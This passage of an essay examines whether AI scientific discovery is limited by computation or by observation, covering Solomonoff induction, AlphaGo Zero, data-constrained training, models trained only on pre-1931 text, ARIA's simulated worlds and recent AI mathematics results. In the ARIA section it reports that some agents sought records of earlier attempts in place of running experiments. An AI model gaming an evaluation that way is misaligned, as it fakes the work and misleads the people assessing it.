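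One commenter replied that Einstein's equations might be about as simple as Newton's for a mind used to curved spaces, and that a theory isn't simpler just because it is easier to calculate with. The physicist answered that Einstein had reasons to consider curved spacetime, including the known laws of electromagnetism, and that three frames of an apple would not supply those reasons. The commenter did not defend the three-frame claim.

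Another commenter raised a more serious problem for Yudkowsky. The predictor has to explain pixels, so its program must describe the law of gravity and also the camera, the apple and a planet below the frame, which take up far more bits than the law. The predictor might therefore choose a more complicated law if that law made the pixels easier to describe.

### Proposing a theory and confirming it

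Much of the disagreement is over what it means to invent a theory "as a hypothesis". The physicist takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would give general relativity a fairly high probability, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote. But if Yudkowsky meant only that the theory would be on the machine's list of hypotheses, the claim is almost trivial for an ideal predictor, because its list includes every computable theory, including general relativity, before it sees any webcam footage.

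A real machine can't list every possible theory, so it would be impressive if it thought of general relativity at all. That could also greatly reduce the observation needed later, because a machine that has both theories can work out where their predictions differ and observe there, though it still has to make those observations. The physicist agrees that an AI could discover physical laws much faster than people did from the same information, but not without the experiments.

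In Yudkowsky's story, two theories survive years of work on the first message. In one, the picture shows objects in five dimensions. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. Brilliant people spend another ten years on the problem without establishing which theory is right. Then a second message arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third message forces a major revision of the physics. Thinking produces the theories and lets the scientists learn far more from each new message, but they still need the messages.

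### When the rules are known

Go is very different from the falling apple, because a program can have a complete description of its world from the start. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which used none. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

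AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win from a given position. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then moved the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the games' actual results. The next search started from better suggestions and found still better moves.

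Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day. In this case, the program's own games were better training data than human games.

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it learned inefficiently. A professional who played three games a day for 50 years would play about 55,000, and the program played about 90 times that many in three days. This inefficiency was manageable because the program needed only computation to generate more games. The games contained no new information about the world, since everything the program learned followed from the rules, which determine what each move does and who has won.

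Reinforcement learning also lets developers of language models turn computation into data, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, writes that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task. If one attempt in a million is correct, each good example takes a million attempts on average. Patel says developers therefore still need many examples from human experts to get the model started. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random.

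### Using the same text again

Ordinary text has no rules that would let a program generate more of it correctly. The simplest way to spend extra computation on a fixed amount of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. Training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

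More passes brought smaller gains. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much new text would have the same value as the repeated text:

Effective text = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is about 15. The table shows the formula's results for different numbers of passes.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text, as a multiple of the original |
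|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Sixteen times as much text would be a large gain, but it is an upper limit, and the formula overestimates the benefit of very long training. In some experiments, models began to get worse after many passes because of overfitting, which means they learned accidental details of their training text that don't help with new text. The gains also required much more computation. With only 100 million tokens, the best model cut the loss by more than half but used about 7,000 times as much computation as the best single-pass model.

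### Training as if computation were free

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how developers should train models with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the models overfit. The researchers largely prevented this by raising weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to up to 30 times the standard level. Larger models then kept improving.

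Averaging the predictions of several models helped even more. The models learned from the same text, but each started from different random values and read the text in a different order, so they made somewhat different mistakes. The best combination Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. A standard model would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match it. From the trend, they estimated that infinitely many, infinitely large models would raise this to 5.17 times.

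A small model could also keep most of the benefit. Researchers used eight models together to write new text, then trained one model on a mixture of that text and the original. This model retained 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the parameters. More surprisingly, a single model could write text that helped train a better model of the same size. The new text contained no new facts about the world, so the gain came from using the original more thoroughly.

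Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took the idea of combining models further in *q0*, citing Solomonoff induction as their inspiration. They saved a series of versions during a few long training runs instead of training every model from scratch. They repeatedly raised the learning rate, which determines how much the model changes at each step, to push the model towards a different solution, then lowered it to let the model settle before saving it. After a few rounds, each version also learned from the predictions of the one before it. Finally, they gave more weight to the versions that were most useful together on text held back from training, a crude practical substitute for Solomonoff's weighting of all possible programs.

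Mandal and colleagues report a 12.9-fold data saving with 100 million tokens and 960 passes in total. They had already reached about 12-fold with 256 passes, so nearly four times as much computation increased the saving only slightly.

A third method is to have an AI rewrite the text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* used a model to make 32 new versions of each web page, which made training 1.48 times as data-efficient. The figure rose to 1.80 when the model instead inserted explanations connecting the parts of a page, making one very long document. But the rewriting model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and some of its knowledge may have entered the new text. The researchers have reasons to think this doesn't explain the whole gain, but they did not train a rewriting model from the same limited text.

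| Method | Real text | Data saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large models combined (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75× | Standard training with repeated text |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size, extrapolated (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 5.17× | Standard training with repeated text |
| Explanations added by another AI (*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*) | 200 million tokens | 1.80× | A carefully tuned model without them |
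| Many saved versions combined (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9× | nanochat, a public program for training small models |

The savings are measured against different baselines, so the table doesn't show that the last method is more than twice as good as the second. Mandal and colleagues' starting point, a combination of eight separately trained models, already gave about a 10-fold saving relative to nanochat.

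If demand for text kept growing at its estimated rate, a one-time fivefold saving would last about two and a half years. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation spent on this stage of training grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule from the previous section, fourfold growth in computation requires twice as much text.

### Do the savings survive in larger models?

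These experiments used very little text by the standards of the AI industry. Kim and colleagues repeated theirs with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the savings will persist with more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) is less optimistic about repeating or paraphrasing text. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of unique text. They found that the ceiling Muennighoff and colleagues had treated as fixed fell as models grew and as they had more text per parameter.

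Their fitted formula lets us calculate the ceiling for models with the usual 20 tokens of unique text per parameter:

| Model size | Most that unlimited repetition is worth, as a multiple of the original text |
|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 20 |
| 100 million | 9 |
| 600 million | 5 |
| 7 billion | 2.5 |
| 70 billion | 1.6 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the models that Qin and colleagues trained, so they could be badly wrong. If they are roughly right, computation is a good substitute for text only in small models, where developers need it least because they could easily get more text. Paraphrasing did better than repetition for the smallest models, but its value fell even faster as models grew. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to write the paraphrases.

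This does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues, who also combined models and let them grow much larger relative to their text. The way developers generate text may matter too. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that writes new text from a limited collection, concentrating on whatever the model has not yet learned from it. Models of 1.1 and 2 billion parameters trained this way did better than models trained on the same amount of unique human text. Qin and colleagues assume that a generated token is never worth more than a new one, and their paraphrases did not adapt to the model. Testing the adaptive system on a much larger model would show whether it avoids their ceiling.

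### How much less data people need

People learn from far less text than any of these methods would allow. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, though at 10 trillion tokens, the low end of his range, it is 50,000-fold. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) similarly compares the 10 million to 100 million words children receive in early childhood with the 1 trillion to 10 trillion that models often receive.

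If we count what people see and otherwise sense as well as the words they encounter, Patel thinks the total would be tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to between 100-fold and 10,000-fold. He doubts that the extra data explains much, because people who are blind or deaf receive far less of it and are just as intelligent. But they still touch things, move around and find out what happens when they act, so the argument does not show that language alone would be enough.

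Feng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the speech a child hears might not be enough data, at least for today's models. They trained small models on transcripts of what young children in 20 families heard and said at home. One model scored an average of 55% on a grammar test when it learned from a single family, and 67% when it learned from all 20. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The full collection had only 2.8 million tokens, far less than a child hears, so more speech might have helped. Transcripts also leave out whatever the family was looking at, and parents rarely explain things that a child can see.

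Larger models learn more from each token, so another suggestion is that AI models are too small. Patel replies that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. The corrected constants from the previous section give a smaller reduction. Chinchilla's excess errors from limited size and limited data were about equal, so removing the first would let the second double without making the model worse overall. The model could then train on 2^(1/0.37), or about 6.5, times less text. The law describes ordinary training, so a better learning method could reduce the data needed further.

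Patel also points out that AI companies can make a lot of money without closing the gap. They can afford to teach a model something very inefficiently if the model then uses it in billions of conversations. This works best for common tasks. A scientist with a new instrument may have only a dozen results to learn from, and no other users to share the cost of collecting more.

### What evolution supplied

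Many people object that comparisons like Patel's leave out evolution. Billions of years of evolution have shaped a baby's brain, whereas a language model starts with random numbers. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that built-in tendencies, such as our readiness to recognise faces and learn languages, are a kind of knowledge, and that all knowledge has to come from somewhere. On this view, people only seem to learn from little data because much of the learning took place during their ancestors' evolution.

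Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain a trained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. The correct figure is about 0.75 gigabytes, because the genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, and this strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good goals to guide it, and that we acquire nearly everything else during our lives.

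This rules out inheriting anything like the contents of a large language model, but a small inheritance could still save a lot of data. In Solomonoff's formula, each bit of correct knowledge a learner starts with lowers the limit on its total squared error by 0.35. One per cent of the genome is 60 million bits, which could make a large difference to a child who hears only 200 million words while growing up.

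Patel's other reply is harder to answer. Even if the first trillions of tokens only make up for what evolution gave us, a trained model should learn new skills about as easily as an educated person. Instead, developers hire hundreds of experts to teach it each skill, while a programmer can learn another language without that many teachers. So either training on text does not supply what evolution gave us, or current models learn less efficiently than people do.

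If evolution mainly gave us a good way of learning, AI researchers might find something similar with much less data than evolution used. Each life provided very little information for natural selection, roughly how many children survived, whereas a researcher can measure exactly what a learning method gets wrong. That supports Forethought's hope that better learning algorithms will be found inside data centres. But if human learning depends on thousands of small adaptations to the world we live in, researchers would need a great deal of data about that world to reproduce them.

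## Can new theories be found in old observations?

Researchers can use historical records to test whether an AI system can find new theories in old observations. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he offered this at a summit in New Delhi as a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

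The test bears on the wider dispute because it holds observation fixed and varies the amount of thinking. If a model passed, it would show that physicists in 1911 already had enough data for a new theory of gravity, and that a machine could find the theory by thinking. A failure would be harder to interpret. Einstein found the theory with hardly any new observations, so a model that can't find it must lack something he had. That might be his ability to reason, or the experience, not contained in any library, that he gained from a lifetime of seeing, moving and dropping things.

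### What Einstein had to work with

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, reviews what physicists knew before general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity worked very well. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all materials fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory, this happens because the mass that resists a push coincidentally equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Einstein took it as a clue that gravity and acceleration might be the same thing. His 1905 theory of special relativity fitted Michelson and Morley's failure to find any change in the speed of light as the Earth moves, but it conflicted with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance.

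The only known failure of Newton's theory was Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets left about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Some astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. General relativity predicts that each orbit turns by an extra angle, in radians, of:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein announced this result in November 1915, a week before he presented the finished theory.

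Other evidence for general relativity came later, when Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight near the Sun in 1919 and when engineers had to correct satellite clocks for relativity decades after that. In 1915 the old observations were still compatible with other theories. Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, had published one in 1913 that agreed with special relativity but predicted no bending of starlight. It got Mercury's orbit wrong, as Newton's theory did, but physicists could still attribute the error to unseen matter near the Sun. A model in Hassabis's test could therefore propose general relativity and cite Mercury's orbit as evidence, but it could not rule out the other theories.

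The choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than it looks, because a complete library up to that year would include Einstein's early work on gravity. He had his central idea in 1907, while writing a review of relativity. He realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity, so acceleration might reproduce every effect of gravity. He published the idea in that review, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though he calculated only half the correct deflection.

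Much of the remaining work was mathematical. Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913 but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to correct the error. A machine that avoided this mistake would be impressive, but researchers would have to limit it to texts from 1906 or earlier to learn whether it could have had the original idea.

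### GPT-1900 and the light quantum

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, chose an even earlier date. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and tried to get it to derive quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to its public description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained it further on physics texts and then on examples of physics answers. Finally, he used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on his physics test, and a later one scored higher.

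According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on an article in *Nature*, Hla described the photoelectric effect to the model and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration. One answer suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. They sounded like physics, but more often imitated the style of old books than connected phenomena.

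Even the good answer falls well short of what Einstein proposed in 1905. He said that light of frequency f comes in packets of energy hf, where h is a constant from Max Planck's work on heat radiation. The maximum energy of the ejected electrons should therefore rise linearly with the frequency of the light, which Robert Millikan confirmed about ten years later. The idea of separate pulses on its own leads to no prediction this specific. It was also not entirely new in 1900, since Newton had thought that light consists of particles.

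The lift was an even bigger hint, because it is the idea that started Einstein towards general relativity. A good answer about gravity would have shown mainly that the model could follow a hint. Hla's rewards may have given hints too, since a scorer that knows modern physics is likely to favour reasoning that points towards it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written.

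### Keeping later knowledge out

Telling a powerful modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be far easier, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

Disguising the problem doesn't work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation. One question set Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing, so it seems to have relied mostly on memory. But it was still right every time on relativity, because the formula is recognisable whatever letters are used. The disguise therefore failed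 in the case that matters most for Hassabis's test.

Researchers train models from scratch on old text to keep out later knowledge, but some still gets in. The best-known example is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier, smaller version could name laws that President Roosevelt signed in 1933. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes.

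Talkie can't take the 1911 test in any case, because people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by 1931. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They have also shown Talkie examples of computer programs, which did not exist in its period, and it wrote a few very simple ones. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the function that decodes it, which required changing one plus sign to a minus.

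Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters whose training text ends in 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and similar traces from the 54 billion tokens of text. When they trained the model to answer questions, they limited each answer to words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The model still had information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to long-running publications, which the library's catalogue can date by their first volume.

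By their measurements, such leaks are rare. They asked TypewriterLM about 1,168 events from after its cutoff, and even by a lenient standard it knew of only seven (0.6%). Talkie knew of about nine (0.9%). But TypewriterLM could correctly date and explain only 6% of the events from before its cutoff, so it may have been trained on later material that it couldn't recall. A more capable model might make much better use of the same leaked pages. One leaked chapter on curved spacetime would also compromise this test more than many leaked facts about Czechoslovakia.

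### Too little text and too little thinking

The models are also weak, which makes their failures hard to interpret. The table uses results from Luo and colleagues. The science questions come from a set of harder school questions. The last column shows how often each model's chat version could date and explain an event from before its cutoff.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Old text (tokens) | School science questions | Past events |
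|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |

Most of the science questions offer four answers, so GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. The questions are in modern English, which puts models trained on older text at some disadvantage. Still, a model that can't answer school science questions is unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, whatever its training texts contain.

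Talkie performs poorly even on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods. Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie did best when the researchers measured only the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, so it has learned more about its period than its written answers show.

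These models were also trained with very little computation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations, and one pass over GPT-1900's original text would take about 4 × 10^20. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 25,000 times as many operations as Talkie and more than a million times as many as one pass over GPT-1900's text. Hassabis's test is supposed to let the amount of thinking vary, but researchers have so far tried only small amounts.

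More computation alone would not fix this, because larger models need more text and the supply from before 1911 can't grow. Much of it is also in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine-read scans was only 30% as efficient as training on copies that people had typed out, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a great improvement, but it would still be far behind the models of 2026.

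Little of the old text is physics, and much of the old physics is not in English. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, although its books also include some science. Its text is almost entirely English, whereas Einstein and Planck wrote in German. Newer projects in other languages have been smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), released in October, gathered 6.7 billion tokens of Polish text dating from 1918 or earlier, and its largest model has 349 million parameters. Checks of the cutoff could not rule out leaks of later text.

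Researchers might get around the shortage by teaching reasoning separately. A computer can check calculations and proofs without using any later physics, so a model trained only on old texts could practise mathematics as AlphaProof did. This would improve its reasoning without giving it new observations, as long as researchers kept modern physics out of the exercises.

### Do language models lack the inventive step?

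Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models would fail for a deeper reason. He borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between working out what follows from given rules (deduction), finding a rule in many examples (induction) and inventing an explanation for something surprising (abduction). Zahavy thinks AI is good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction. He grants that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even have caught the mistake that set Einstein back two years, but he thinks it could not come up with the assumptions.

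According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. But he argues, for two reasons, that they can't invent a cause nobody has yet put into words.

The first is that a model learns by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory made almost none. A machine searching for the shortest description of the data might have added a planet like Vulcan and stopped there. The second is that Einstein imagined what a falling person would feel, whereas a language model has only words. Zahavy therefore recommends world models such as DeepMind's Genie, which simulate an environment that an AI can act in. It could then repeat the thought experiment by cutting a simulated lift's cable.

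An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gives some support to the first reason. They trained a model on the orbits in many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model produced a different wrong law for each system instead of finding the law of gravity. The data was plentiful, so the model must have lacked something else.

Einstein did have an error to work with. His 1913 draft theory could not explain Mercury's orbit, and Zahavy lists this among the reasons Einstein abandoned it in 1915. Zahavy also argues that curved space makes physics more complicated before it makes it simpler, so a machine that prefers simple theories would never reach Einstein's theory. That is a good objection to a machine that improves its theory in small steps, but Solomonoff's ideal predictor compares complete theories, so a complicated intermediate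 stage would not affect its choice. This part of the problem is a search problem, which more computation or better methods might solve.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two of the several replies to the second reason. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, without an imagined lift. But Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, and the latter did not exist in 1911. Michael Farmer suggests that some discoveries consist in recognising that two known things are the same, which a diagram can reveal as well as a body can. Einstein's idea about gravity and acceleration may be one of these discoveries.

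Balani and Panda's own example is Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Nobody can feel a quantum of energy, so his proposal did not depend on physical sensation. Balani and Panda say Planck could not accept classical theory's prediction that a hot object should give off infinite energy. They conclude that a machine will abandon a bad theory only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, whereas a language model uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one.

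Historians usually tell the story of Planck's discovery differently. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had just measured heat radiation at long wavelengths in Berlin, and their results contradicted the formula Planck had been defending. Within days he found a new formula that fitted the data, then spent about two months trying to explain why it worked. The problem of infinite energy seems to have played little part. On this account, Planck's discovery began with a new observation, which fits the view that data is scarce better than it fits Balani and Panda's argument.

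Balani and Panda's point about energy is also less convincing than the evidence they cite for it. In one experiment, a model with 70 billion parameters answered every familiar problem about orbits correctly but only 17% of the unfamiliar ones. The spread of its next-word probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly changed. A model that can't detect when it is likely to be wrong will have trouble detecting that a theory needs replacing. But developers can add a check that detects errors and makes the model try again, without making the errors consume energy. Balani and Panda have not tested whether their proposal would work better than such a check.

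In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think the skill AI lacks is asking the right questions and inventing principles to guide a new theory. They observe that AI has gone through the history of physics backwards, from programs that searched for equations to systems such as AlphaFold, which predict very well but explain little. Mathematics offers some evidence against a permanent limit. Mullainathan calls AI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May 2026 a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

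### Worlds with hidden rules

The British research agency ARIA avoided the problem of leaked knowledge by making up its own laws of nature. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps these rules secret so they don't end up in training data. Unlike a model in Hassabis's test, ARIA's AI system can make new observations.

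The system, called Albert, uses one language model in several roles. Albert first explores the world with three to six instruments. One role then proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. In early trials, some agents looked for the records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA locked those records away.

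Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds, and those worlds had some rules that no model ARIA tried could find. Newer models did much better overall than those from six months earlier.

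The scores are somewhat generous. ARIA counts the best of three attempts in each world and does not penalise wrong rules, so a model can list many guesses without lowering its score. ARIA also warns that if AI models helped to design such worlds, the rules might suit AI models. Even so, the scores are better evidence of discovery than anything from GPT-1900, because no model could have read the answers.

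Observation seems not to have been the main limit in these worlds, because Albert could run new experiments for up to a day and still missed at least two of the five rules in physics. It may have chosen the wrong experiments or failed to see the pattern in the results. Real laboratories are slower and more expensive. In a second test, ARIA charged Albert for each experiment while it looked for the best mixture of 40 compounds. Letting Albert write programs or remember good strategies from earlier attempts made surprisingly little difference.

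ARIA's worlds would also allow a cleaner version of Hassabis's test, with strong models and no risk of leaks from history. Researchers could stop Albert halfway through its experiments and make two copies. One would continue to experiment, while the other would get no new observations but as much computation as it could use. If both found the same rules, the observations from the first half would have been enough, given more computation. If only the first copy found them, researchers could give its later results to the second copy to see whether the second copy had lacked data or been unable to use it.

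## AI discovery where checking is fast and where experiments are slow

ARIA's system could experiment for a day without a break because its worlds existed only inside a computer. In real science, software can check some mathematical proofs in minutes, but testing a lung drug takes years of trials. If thinking limits invention, AI should be producing new ideas in every field, whereas if observation and experiment limit it, AI's discoveries should cluster in fields that need little of either. By late 2026 they mostly did, although those fields also differ from the others in ways that might explain the pattern.

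### A conjecture that was false

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one gives about 2n pairs, but other spacings can give more. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs. Using numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in many more ways, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

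In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics, but was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

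The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems with more symmetries. Number theorists had known for decades that such systems exist, but geometers had not expected them to matter for distances in a plane.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) discusses why nobody had found the disproof earlier. Sawin explains that the most natural way to extend Erdős's method is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives the same result as the grid, so there seemed to be no reason to try a series of them. The model instead kept the size of the numbers fixed and moved to larger and larger systems. Bloom adds that a person would have had to spend a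 lot of time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, and also know the relevant number theory. He thinks AI often succeeds by persisting with approaches that people dismiss and drawing on far more techniques than any one person knows.

This looks like recombination, which Muthukrishna and Henrich consider a main source of invention. Number theorists had the tools to solve the geometers' problem. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians, finds it uncomfortable that specialisation may have caused his field to miss good results. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that, without internet access, reached the same central construction after 15 rounds of exploration. The researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had announced its answer, so the test was not blind, but the result suggests that the ideas to be combined were already in the literature.

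Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try every possible set of them. For the model's proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is only one bit, but Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered looking for one. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, which would mean the model needed a lot of trying but few new ideas. He also guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would have needed a much longer list.

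### A proof with a new idea in it

Gowers also bet that AI mathematics was not about to reach a plateau. Five months later OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations such as x − y = 3, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around as on a clock. It says that even when some choice of values would satisfy 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof means that many of the approximate methods computer scientists already use are about as good as any fast method can be.

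Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, describes the release in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a code is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors). She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. But OpenAI had also written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people could rely on the result before they understood it.

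The proof is harder to dismiss as recombination than the unit distance result, because its central construction was not in the literature. According to Aaronson, the model used about three hours of computation for each problem it solved. OpenAI had tried it on about 4,000 problems, so if the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model used about 32 hours of computation per success. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier group of results, puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, excluding the cost of training the model. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of those ten problems for at least a decade.

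### An attack that anyone could run

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of breaking a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

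Several copies of the model read the published research, worked on the mathematics and tested their ideas by computer. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. One copy rejected the key idea too soon, and another made it work. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the project. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics.

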